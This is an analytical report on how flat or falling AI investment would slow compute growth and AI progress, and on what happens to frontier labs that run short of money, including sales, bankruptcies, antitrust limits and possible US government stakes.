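Companies add to the world's stock of AI chips every year, so the stock can keep growing even when spending doesn't. Chipmakers sold the equivalent of about 19 million H100s between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If customers kept spending the same amount each year, each dollar bought 1.4 times as much performance as the year before, and nobody retired any chips, the stock would grow by 86% in the first year and 65% in the second.

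| | Past growth continues (2.6-fold a year) | Spending stays flat | Spending halves, then stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 31 million | 31 million | 31 million |
| Mid-2027 | 81 million | 58 million | 44 million |
| Mid-2028 | 210 million | 95 million | 63 million |
| Mid-2029 | 545 million | 147 million | 89 million |

If spending halved, the stock would still grow by more than 40% a year, but by 2029 it would be only about a sixth as large as if the past trend had continued.

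Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, argues that past investment has already "baked in" much of the coming growth. A reader had told him that a burst bubble would slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet, because AI depends on exponential growth in investment and staff. Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in computing investment would slow AI a lot. But he thought a cut might take a couple of years to have an effect, and by then new advances might have attracted more investment. The reader then thought a self-reinforcing cycle of low investment and slow progress was less likely.

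Construction times partly support Todd. A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so many of the sites due to open in 2027 and 2028 are already under construction. But a company can often put off buying the chips, the most expensive part, until the building is nearly ready. If lenders refused to finance them, the slowdown would begin in less than two years. Todd also conceded that falling share prices are now more likely to reduce investment than when he first wrote about the subject, because companies borrow more to pay for computing power.

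### The effective-compute calculation

Better algorithms also make up for missing chips. A new method that trains an equally good model with a third as many operations has the same benefit as three times as many chips. *Effective compute* is the computing power used in training multiplied by this gain from better algorithms.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (Epoch AI's 90% range is fourfold to sixfold). Estimates of algorithmic progress are much less certain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates a 3.5-fold improvement a year, with a 95% range from about 2-fold to 37-fold. If algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute has been growing 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year.

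Now suppose spending on training goes flat and hardware improves 1.4-fold a year. Effective compute then grows 1.4 × 3 = 4.2-fold. If each tenfold increase in effective compute brings about the same improvement in a model, the right comparison is between the logarithms:

new pace / old pace = ln(4.2) / ln(15) = 0.53

Progress that used to take one year would take about 23 months.

The table shows the same calculation under different assumptions. Each row compares the new pace with the pace if training compute had kept growing fivefold and algorithms had kept improving at their earlier rate.

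| Assumption | Training compute (yearly growth) | Algorithms (yearly growth) | Effective compute (yearly growth) | Share of old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 5x | 3x | 15x | 100% |
| Spending flat | 1.4x | 3x | 4.2x | 53% |
| Flat, slower hardware | 1.3x | 3x | 3.9x | 50% |
| Flat, faster hardware | 1.49x | 3x | 4.5x | 55% |
| Flat, algorithms always slow | 1.4x | 2x | 2.8x | 45% |
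| Flat, algorithms always fast | 1.4x | 10x | 14x | 67% |
| Spending halves (first year) | 0.7x | 3x | 2.1x | 27% |
| Flat, algorithms slow down with compute | 1.4x | 1.26x | 1.8x | 21% |

Within this range, the assumption about hardware barely changes the estimate, but the assumption about algorithms changes it a lot. If researchers can keep improving algorithms without more computing power, flat spending roughly halves the pace of AI progress. If algorithmic progress slows as much as growth in computing power does, flat spending cuts the pace by four-fifths.

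Halving the budget slows progress most in the first year. If spending then stays flat and algorithms keep improving, the pace recovers to 53% of the old trend, and total progress over three years comes to 44% of what the trend would have produced. A 22% cut, about what the hyperscalers would need to make if each spent only its own cash, would reduce the first year's pace to 44% of the trend. These figures assume that chip rents don't fall. If a crash also halved rents, half the money would rent as many chips as before.

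Labs could soften the slowdown by training for longer. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an Epoch AI breakdown of the growth in training compute since 2018, in which the number of chips grew 1.7-fold a year, the length of runs 1.5-fold and the speed of chips 1.4-fold. If labs kept lengthening their runs at that rate while spending on chips stayed flat, progress would continue at 68% of the old pace. They couldn't keep this up for long, because a 145-day run would grow to 326 days after two years. Longer runs would also tie up chips that cost money to rent.

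### How much of the slowdown would happen anyway

Fivefold growth in training compute would be hard to sustain even with generous investors. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is about the rate to expect if capex grows by 70% a year and each dollar buys 49% more performance. The largest laboratories can increase their training compute faster than this only by taking a bigger share of the world's chips or by using more of their own chips for their biggest runs.

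Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's AI computing power, and the amount they use grows a third faster than the total, they will have about 80% of it within five years. Their computing power must then grow no faster than the whole industry's. To keep it growing fourfold a year, companies would then have to more than double their capital spending annually.

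Flat spending would slow progress less if training compute would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year. Effective compute would then grow 4.2-fold a year instead of 7.5-fold, which is 71% of the pace on a log scale. In that case, attributing the entire drop from 15-fold growth to the crunch overstates its effect.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, treats the data-center investments announced by large companies as a sign of sustained commitment to increasing computing power. But companies can still cancel data centers they have only announced.

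### When algorithms also need computing power

Whitfill and colleagues model how a slowdown in computing power would affect AI's *time horizon*. The research organization METR defines this as the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C the computing power used for training, A the gain from better algorithms and E the computing power used for experiments. In the first equation, the time horizon depends on effective compute. In the second, experiments improve the algorithms. β sets how much harder further improvements are to find as algorithms get better, and λ sets how much running more experiments helps.

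After a while, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of the computing power for research and development, the growth of both A and C depends on the growth of that total. The time horizon then also grows in proportion to it, provided that F is a power law, meaning that multiplying effective compute by a given amount always multiplies the horizon by the same amount. If computing power grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. (These growth rates are logarithmic, like the paces in the table.)

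Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's computing power for research and development grew at nearly the same rate. The model implies that the time horizon would take about 25 months to double if that computing power grew only 1.4-fold a year.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on a milder slowdown. They used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, under which its computing power grows at about the old rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In their model, AI reaches 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay for 80% reliability is seven years.

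A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months until 2028 and every fourteen months from then on. A milestone two doublings beyond the 2028 level arrives 14 months late, while one eight doublings beyond it arrives 56 months late. A crunch in 2027 might therefore make little difference to the next generation of models but a big difference to those expected in the 2030s.

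To test the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use much the same algorithms, so differences between them mostly reflect training compute. A straight line on logarithmic scales fitted the 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.906, or 0.949 after adjusting for how efficiently developers used their compute. Models with ten times the training compute had time horizons nearly three times as long.

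The fit flattened slightly for the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven, so their main forecast may understate the effects of a slowdown.

They tested only the link between training compute and the time horizon. Their claim that experiments limit algorithmic progress matters more for a crunch, but it rests on an assumption they call contestable. Computing power, staff and spending all grew together from 2019 to 2025, so the trend can't show which of them led to the better algorithms.

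They also added researchers to the model. Using estimates for OpenAI and assuming staff grew 1.6-fold a year, they found that halving the growth of computing power reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. With the same estimates, if flat spending cut the growth of computing power from fivefold to 1.4-fold a year, the time horizon would grow at 31% of its old pace. Even this assumes that the laboratory keeps hiring through a funding crisis.

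*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) was more optimistic about algorithms. It expected limits on computing power to slow the growth of time horizons only "somewhat", because companies would invest more in algorithms to compensate. That makes sense if chips or electricity are scarce, since a rich company can hire more researchers instead. A company that has run out of money is much less able to do so.

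### Could AI researchers make up for the missing money?

In 2025, the METR researchers extrapolated from OpenAI's o1 model, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. They also expected AI to take over a substantial part of AI research once its time horizon reached tens of hours. A laboratory that couldn't afford more researchers could then use AI agents to write code, design experiments and analyze results, and its progress would depend less on outside money.

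Agents need chips too, but chips have become much better at running them. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Much of the difference comes from the memory and faster connections of Nvidia's newer chips, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). But in a test with a real model, the article reports, one of these chips achieved only about half the estimated output. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, because Nvidia's next generation should improve on the current one by about 2.2-fold, whereas the current one improved on its predecessor 8-fold.

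The version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes staff gives a rough estimate of how much research the agents would have to do to offset flat spending. If research labor grows 1.6-fold a year, progress continues at 31% of the old pace. If agents raised that growth to fivefold a year, progress would continue at 61%. Restoring the old pace entirely would take about 22-fold growth a year.

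This version assumes that more labor can always replace some of the missing experiments. But a thousand agents may produce more ideas than the laboratory has chips to test. Agents could still help by choosing experiments better, testing ideas on smaller models and finding mistakes before an expensive run begins.

Agents and experiments also run on the same limited supply of chips. A laboratory with 100,000 chips for research might use 20,000 to run agents and 80,000 for experiments. If it doubled the number of agents without getting more chips, it would have to cut its experiments by a quarter. This would speed up research only if the extra agents raised the productivity of the remaining experiments by more than a third.

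## What happens to a laboratory that runs out of money

If a frontier laboratory ran out of money, its models would probably survive, but the laboratory might not remain an independent developer. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are files that a new owner can copy and run. Researchers are harder to transfer because they can quit, and since 2024 the companies interested in struggling AI developers have mostly wanted their researchers.

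A laboratory in trouble has five main ways out:

| Way out | Model weights | Researchers | Computing contracts | Safety commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New shares at a lower price | Laboratory keeps them | Stay, unless their shares are now worth too little | Laboratory keeps them | Remain, though new investors may want changes |
| Emergency money from a supplier | Laboratory keeps them, but may have to license them | Mostly stay | Supplier accepts less or later payment | Remain, but the supplier gains influence |
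| License-and-hire deal | Laboratory keeps them and the buyer can use them | Most join the buyer | Usually stay with the laboratory | Bind only the company the researchers left |
| Purchase or merger | Go to the buyer | Join the buyer if they want to | Usually go to the buyer | Buyer can rewrite voluntary ones |
| Bankruptcy | Go to the winning bidder, or stay after a reorganization | Free to leave | Laboratory can drop them | May lapse unless the law, a contract or the court preserves them |

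### New money on worse terms

In a *down round*, a laboratory sells shares at a lower price than last time. It keeps its assets, but its ownership changes. Earlier investors often have a right to extra shares when the price falls, so founders and staff lose the most, and researchers have a reason to leave.

Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, shrank in 2024 without being absorbed. It reportedly lost more than $30 million in the first quarter on revenue of less than $5 million. Its chief executive resigned in March, and in April it laid off about a tenth of its staff. In June investors put in about $80 million. Suppliers reportedly gave up about five times as much, forgiving about $100 million of debt and releasing the company from another $300 million of future payments.

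A rescue saved Stability AI, and the company was still independent when the advertising group WPP invested in March 2025. But several members of its best-known team, the researchers behind Stable Diffusion, had left and founded a competitor, Black Forest Labs.

Suppliers can have a stronger reason to help than ordinary investors. At Fernhill Compute, the invented data-center company, running a chip costs about 51 cents an hour. If a laboratory can pay only $1.50 of its $3 hourly rent and nobody else wants the chip, Fernhill still earns about $1 an hour by keeping the laboratory as a customer, and it can ask for shares in place of the unpaid rent. If another customer would pay $3, Fernhill gives up $1.50 an hour by keeping the laboratory. Suppliers therefore have the most reason to help in a general slump, when their own lenders may be pressing them for money.

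### Licensing the models and hiring the staff

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the roughly 70 employees of Inflection AI, including two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion nine months earlier. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive license to Inflection's models. Inflection kept its models but switched to selling software to businesses and stopped trying to build frontier models.

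Google made a similar deal in August 2024 with Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Google paid $2.7 billion and hired the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, to work on Gemini, according to PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026). Character.AI kept its app but largely stopped building its own large models.

These deals let the buyer hire the team without taking on the company's debts. They may also be faster than a merger, but competition law can still apply. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger because the staff and their know-how together amounted to a business. It cleared the deal in September 2024 after finding that Inflection was not a strong competitor.

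A buyer may still face lawsuits. Google later became a defendant in a case over the suicide of a teenager who had used Character.AI, and a court let the case proceed, according to *Disney наняла сотрудников Character.AI и хочет получить её технологии* (2026).

### xAI's merger with SpaceX

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. GDN Online's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record setting deal* reports that xAI's investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, and that some executives could take cash instead. xAI's owners therefore got about a fifth of the combined company, and SpaceX needed little cash for the most expensive acquisition in history.

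The deal wasn't clearly a rescue, since xAI had announced a $20 billion funding round a month earlier. Elon Musk also controlled both companies, so the deal is weak evidence about whether an unrelated company would take on a laboratory's losses.

The merger gave xAI access to far more money. AI accounted for $16.4 billion of SpaceX's $19.6 billion in capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 (Sriram, 2026, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*). But most of SpaceX's AI revenue came from renting out computing power. The merger preserved and expanded xAI's data centers, and xAI's competitors now use part of them.

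### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, saying it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The timing matches the funding squeeze, but the company also faced lawsuits and investigations over harm to children. It had failed to find a buyer or investor, and *Disney наняла сотрудников Character.AI* reports that the legal risks had deterred candidates. The case is therefore better evidence of how bankruptcy divides up an AI company than of the squeeze's effects.

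Disney had already hired 66 of Character.ai's 86 employees (Stenlund, 2026, *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*). It will pay them a total of $60 million a year, plus another $30 million for those who stay (Laughing Place, *After Hiring its CEO, Disney is Spending $60 million on Character.ai Employees*). Disney bid only $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to much of the technology.

A new company called Smirks and Pangs, backed by the venture fund Octave, won the auction for the app, brand and models on 2 December. It offered $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. That is less than 1% of what Google had paid two years earlier. A judge still had to approve both sales at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

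The fate of the safety commitments is less clear. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) examined the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November, before the auction raised its bid. Character.AI's promises in the contract about user consent, age checks and regulators expired when the sale closed. The buyer made no privacy or safety commitments for after the sale, and the contract called for a court order that imposed no duties on the buyer beyond those it had accepted.

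*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that the buyer is committed to maintaining the platform's standards and that accounts belonging to users under 18 won't transfer. The exclusion of those accounts is a term of the sale, but the commitment to standards may be only a public statement.

For a frontier laboratory, the computing contracts would matter much more. US bankruptcy law lets a company keep or reject a contract, and often lets it transfer the contract to a buyer. If the company rejects the contract, the supplier can claim damages but usually has to share the available money with other creditors. The law also caps a landlord's claim for future rent, at about three years' worth if twenty years remain on the lease. Anthropic could therefore escape most of the rent on its twenty-year lease in Kentucky, but Google would probably remain liable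 for its guarantee of that lease.

Researchers can leave while a laboratory is in bankruptcy. Dick (2026), in *Character.AI Ch. 11 Tests New Model For Preserving AI Value*, notes that an AI company's value can depend on unfinished technology and on the employees who know how to develop it. A laboratory may therefore lose much of its value in a few weeks, whereas a factory keeps its machines during a long court case.

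### What the big investors own

| Investor | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% in October 2025, probably less since; license to models and products through 2032 | Bought shares in November 2026 |
| Amazon | Agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion | 14.7%, without votes |
| Google | No known stake | 13.7%, without votes |
| Nvidia | Invested $30 billion | Bought shares in November 2026 |

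Amazon would own 23.8% of Anthropic if it converted all its notes into shares, but it chose not to waive a cap on its ownership, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Notes are normally debt until they convert, so if Anthropic went bankrupt first, Amazon would probably rank ahead of shareholders for repayment.

No investor can take over Anthropic just by buying shares on the stock exchange. A single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and the independent Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. These safeguards would weaken if Anthropic couldn't pay its debts, because its creditors and a bankruptcy court would have a say in any sale.

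A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, so a buyer would normally need the foundation's agreement. In February 2025 the board rejected a $97.4 billion offer from a group led by Musk.

Microsoft has less need to buy OpenAI because it already has a license to the models. US bankruptcy law generally lets a licensee keep using licensed technology even if the owner goes bankrupt. Microsoft would mainly lack the researchers, and it came close to hiring them in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and Microsoft offered jobs to him and his colleagues. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him, and Altman returned to OpenAI within days.

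### Could anyone afford a takeover?

Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion around 1 December. At that price, Alphabet would have to pay about $1.2 trillion for the 86.3% it doesn't own. Its $265.1 billion in cash and securities would cover only about a fifth of that, but it could pay with new shares. Alphabet was worth $3.49 trillion on 16 November, according to Asianet Newsable, so its existing shareholders would keep about 74% of the combined company. Amazon, worth $2.79 trillion, could do the same and leave its shareholders with about 70%. These estimates ignore the premium buyers usually pay.

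A laboratory that had run out of money would be much cheaper to buy. If Anthropic's value fell by 90%, Alphabet could buy the shares it doesn't already own for about $121 billion, less than half of its cash and securities. The bigger problem would be paying Anthropic's bills afterwards. Alphabet would no longer need outside money to cover the $114.5 billion that Anthropic has promised Google, because it would be paying itself. But Anthropic would still owe Amazon $110 billion unless it renegotiated that contract or dropped it in bankruptcy.

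Anthropic is a long way from running out of money. It had about $131 billion on hand before its listing, according to thezvi, and then raised nearly $118 billion more. Even if it lost money as fast as OpenAI, its cash would last more than five years.

OpenAI is more likely to need rescuing, and Microsoft could just about afford it. In the latest quarter, Microsoft's free cash flow would have covered OpenAI's adjusted operating loss with about $7.7 billion left over. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are already in both figures, so they cancel out. But OpenAI's contract with Oracle could soon use up that surplus if OpenAI's revenue doesn't grow fast enough.

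### The competition-law obstacle

US law forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition. Regulators measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. If five laboratories each had 20% of a market, the total would be 5 × 20² = 2,000. If two of them merged, the total would rise to 40² + 3 × 20² = 2,800. Under the 2023 merger guidelines, regulators presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the total by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800.

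Regulators would probably challenge a Google takeover of Anthropic, because both companies develop frontier models. Amazon and Microsoft compete less directly with the laboratories in developing models, but a regulator might worry that they would keep an acquired laboratory's models off competing clouds. Nvidia could raise a similar concern if it owned a laboratory while supplying chips to that laboratory's competitors. Nvidia abandoned its purchase of the chip designer Arm in February 2022, two months after the US Federal Trade Commission sued to block it.

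The *failing-firm defense* lets a company buy a competitor that would otherwise disappear. If one of the five laboratories closed, the other four might each end up with 25% of the market, and the squares of their market shares would add up to 2,500. A takeover would bring that total to 2,800, but customers would have four laboratories to choose from either way, and a takeover might keep the failing laboratory's team and technology in use.

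The US guidelines set three conditions:

- The company can't pay its debts in the near future.
- It couldn't reorganize successfully in bankruptcy.
- It has tried in good faith to find a buyer that would harm competition less, and failed.

OpenAI might not meet the second condition even if it ran out of cash. It takes in about $10 billion a quarter, so it could use bankruptcy to drop some of its computing contracts, stop training new models and rely on revenue from its existing ones. A court could consider that a successful reorganization, even if investors thought OpenAI was finished as a frontier laboratory.

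The third condition is also hard to meet, because any offer above liquidation value can count as a reasonable alternative, even if a competitor would pay much more. Character.AI couldn't find a buyer before its bankruptcy, but its auction drew a winning bidder and a backup bidder for the platform. OpenAI would have far fewer potential buyers, since one that kept training its models would have to cover losses that, at the latest rate, exceed $40 billion a year.

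A short crunch might end before regulators reach a decision. In April 2020 the CMA provisionally accepted that Deliveroo, a food-delivery company, would fail without an investment from Amazon. The CMA withdrew that finding in June because Deliveroo's finances had improved, but later approved the deal for other reasons.

### What a takeover preserves

If two equally large laboratories merged and put all their training compute into one model, it would have twice the compute either could have used alone. Effective compute has recently grown 15-fold a year, so doubling it is worth about a quarter of a year of progress (ln(2) / ln(15)). The gain would come only once, and the industry would lose a research program that might have tried different ideas.

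But closing the laboratory would end that program too. Other companies could still rent its chips and hire its researchers, so a takeover mainly preserves a team that works well together and its unfinished experiments.

How much of a laboratory survives a sale would depend heavily on the buyer's existing research. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and ran it alongside its own laboratory, Google Brain, for nine years, but merged the two in April 2023, when it was under pressure from ChatGPT. If Google bought Anthropic during a capital crunch, it would have little reason to pay for separate Gemini and Claude programs. Amazon and Microsoft have weaker models of their own, so they would have more reason to keep a laboratory they bought largely intact.

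## Whether the US government would step in

The US government could afford to cover a frontier laboratory's losses during a capital crunch, but Congress hasn't approved money to do so. Officials could give modest help under existing laws. A rescue as large as OpenAI's losses would probably need a vote in Congress, where Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027.

The Trump administration said in 2025 that it wouldn't bail out AI companies. It has since taken shares in dozens of other companies and talked about taking shares in AI companies too. But the main proposal from an AI lab was to give the government shares for free, which wouldn't bring the lab any money.

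### The forms public money can take

The US Constitution allows the government to spend only what Congress has appropriated, meaning approved by law for a purpose. A president who wants to help an AI company without a new vote in Congress must use money or lending powers that Congress approved earlier, often for something else.

| Form of help | What the company gets | Existing legal authority | New vote in Congress? |
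|---|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | Cheaper loans, or loans it couldn't otherwise get | Energy Department loan programs, for power projects; Defense Production Act, for defense industries | Yes, for a large guarantee to a laboratory |
| Equity stake | Cash, if the government pays for new shares | Grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chipmaking; otherwise unclear | Yes, for a large purchase |
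| Purchase contract | Revenue | Ordinary procurement law | No, if it fits an agency's budget |
| Defense or energy research budget | Contracts, grants or shared machines | Yearly spending laws | Yes, every year |
| Tax relief | A lower tax bill | Tax law | Yes, for a new tax credit |
| Regulatory relief | Lower costs or easier borrowing | Agencies' power to write rules | Often not |
| Emergency lending | Loans, or a buyer for its bonds | Federal Reserve Act | No |
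| Takeover of stranded sites | The purchase price | None made for this purpose | Yes, for the money |

A *loan guarantee* needs the smallest appropriation. The government promises to repay the lender if the borrower can't, and under a 1990 law Congress has to set aside only the expected loss. The invented Alder Labs, with its 10% yearly risk of default, has about a 41% chance of defaulting within five years. If a default again caused a 60% loss, guaranteeing $100 million of Alder's debt would take an appropriation of roughly $25 million. The same guarantee for Millbrook Cloud, which is much safer and hardly needs one, would take about $1.5 million.

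A lending program may therefore be able to lend much less than its headline size. In July 2025 Congress gave the Pentagon $500 million to support up to $100 billion of loans for critical minerals and related industries. The $500 million can support that much lending only if expected losses average 0.5% or less. If the borrowers were as risky as Alder, it would support about $2 billion.

The Energy Department's programs finance power, not chips. In November 2025 the department lent $1 billion towards restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's electricity. Such a loan can keep a data center from sitting idle for lack of power, but it doesn't help an AI laboratory pay for the computing capacity it rents.

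An *equity stake* brings a company cash only if the government pays for new shares. At OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, 5% of the company is worth $62.5 billion. If the government bought new shares for that sum, the money would cover about 17 months of OpenAI's losses at their latest adjusted rate. If OpenAI donated the shares, it would get no cash, but the government would have a financial interest in the company's survival.

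Under a *purchase contract*, an agency buys AI services as it would any other service. A lab could try to borrow against the contract, as landlords borrow against a hyperscaler's lease. But federal contracts usually let the government cancel without cause, so lenders would trust them less than a long private lease.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, can lend in an emergency without a vote in Congress if the Treasury secretary approves. Since 2010 the law has required emergency lending programs to serve a broad group of borrowers and exclude insolvent ones, so the Fed couldn't create one for OpenAI alone. When it bought corporate bonds in 2020, it mostly chose companies with investment-grade ratings. A similar program in 2027 would help Alphabet and perhaps Oracle. CoreWeave, whose bonds are rated junk, and OpenAI, which has no rating, probably wouldn't qualify.

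### From Friar's "backstop" to government stakes

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". She soon withdrew the remark (Tangermann, *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*). Sam Altman added that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers.

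His denial didn't cover tax relief. In late October OpenAI had asked the White House to help extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. If the credit applied to the full cost of a $41 billion site, it would be worth about $14 billion. Congress would have to change the law first.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, promised "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that "If one fails, others will take its place." A few weeks later he warned that a reversal in AI investment could cause a recession and said "We can’t afford to go backwards", according to Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*.

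Sacks's two views are compatible. He first refused to rescue a single company that its competitors could replace, while his second remark was about the whole industry. His first argument would apply if OpenAI failed while Google and Anthropic kept going. If lenders stopped funding nearly every AI company at once, officials could use his second to justify stepping in.

The administration had already agreed in August 2025 to put $8.9 billion of public money into the chipmaker Intel for 9.9% of its shares. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) reports that $5.7 billion of this came from CHIPS Act grants that Intel had been awarded but not yet paid. The other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a program for military chips. The administration therefore bought the shares with money Congress had already approved, and didn't ask for a new vote.

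Intel's directors apparently felt they had little choice about giving the government a stake. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, describes board papers from an unsealed shareholder lawsuit. According to the papers, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The full meeting notes remain sealed, and directors have a reason to record government pressure in case shareholders sue them. Still, the papers suggest that an administration can obtain a stake in a company that depends on it for money or permits, even without a specific law.

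By late October 2026, the administration had announced 43 deals involving shares or rights to buy them, worth around $30 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint. At least 16 were in metals, minerals and other natural resources, 14 were in chips and nine were in quantum computing. Analysts told the Journal that the legal authority for many of the deal structures was untested. None of the deals the article describes was with a frontier AI laboratory.

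$30 billion is small next to spending on AI. At their latest rate, the five hyperscalers' capex reaches that sum in about twelve days.

The Intel deal has been profitable on paper, which makes further deals more appealing to Trump. The government's shares were once worth as much as $61 billion but had fallen to roughly $41 billion by late October. In November Trump said the gain was $60 billion to $70 billion, about twice what the government would have made by selling at the late-October price.

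### The proposal to give away 5%

OpenAI first discussed a government stake with the White House in 2025. Trump confirmed the talks in June 2026, a few days after Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that under OpenAI's plan, companies would donate shares to a fund that could pay dividends to American households.

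In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the US government a 5% stake in the company, and that the plan could extend to other AI developers. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, values the OpenAI stake at $42.6 billion, based on the company's March valuation, and adds that the plan may need an act of Congress.

Trump's cabinet disagreed about what to do with any shares. According to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted them to go into Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a form of sovereign wealth fund. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the whole idea.

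Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, told Semafor that AI companies are so highly valued that the government would have to spend far more on a stake than it did on Intel, and that it may wait a very long time for dividends. A crunch would make a stake less expensive by lowering valuations, but it would also lengthen the wait for dividends, because a laboratory short of cash has none to pay out.

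### What officials have said since the squeeze began

No senior official is known to have repeated or withdrawn Sacks's "no federal bailout" promise since October 2026. That month, Trump said he might consider deals with OpenAI and Anthropic like the one with Intel, but he ruled out nationalizing the leading laboratories, according to Sen's *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia*.

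Asked on 23 November whether he had considered a stake in Nvidia, Trump told CNBC that he "would have loved it", and joked about his own Justice Department suing for insider trading. He then told the New York Post, "maybe I should do it", and said it was "probably not too late", according to Mint's *Maybe I should do it*. On 1 December White House officials told Semafor that people should take the idea seriously, though Trump still hadn't raised it with Nvidia.

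Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reports that Bessent objected to the stake because Nvidia doesn't need government aid. The article doesn't date his objection, which may be from August 2025, when he made the same point just after the Intel deal.

Nvidia doesn't need the money. It earned $65.3 billion in its latest quarter, more than twice what the government has put into all 43 deals. At its 25 November price of about $148 a share, the company was worth roughly $3.6 trillion, so a stake the size of the government's in Intel would cost around $360 billion at market prices. The government also has no unpaid grants to Nvidia that it could convert into shares, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*.

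The US government has other leverage. Nvidia needs export licenses to sell advanced chips abroad, and since January 2026 the government has taken a cut of some sales to China. The administration also lobbied for Jensen Huang's return as chief executive. Huang denies that Trump pressured the board but says the administration gave the board assurances.

A stake in Nvidia could still draw the government into the AI industry's debts. The conservative podcast host Daniel Horowitz notes that Nvidia's accounts list up to $118 billion of guarantees for other companies. As a shareholder, the government wouldn't have to pay them. But if Nvidia's customers defaulted, the payouts would reduce the value of the government's stake, and officials might prefer to help the customers. Nvidia could pay the full $118 billion from about two quarters of profit at the latest rate, so the pressure on officials would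 become serious only if Nvidia's sales fell too.

### What Congress has funded

US agencies' purchases from the AI laboratories are small compared with the laboratories' costs. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's latest adjusted loss works out to about $118 million a day, so even the full $200 million would cover less than two days of losses.

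The agreements also depend on good relations with the government. By March 2026 Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon, and in June the Commerce Department temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's newest models.

The Pentagon's own AI budget is larger. The department requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, but most of that was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Even if Congress had given the entire sum to OpenAI, it would have covered less than four months of the company's losses.

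The Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories, has even less money for AI models. In 2025 Congress gave it $150 million to prepare scientific data and build models. That November Trump ordered the department to connect its supercomputers and data in a project called the Genesis Mission, and in December the department announced $320 million of investments in it. The order itself provided no new money, because only Congress can do that.

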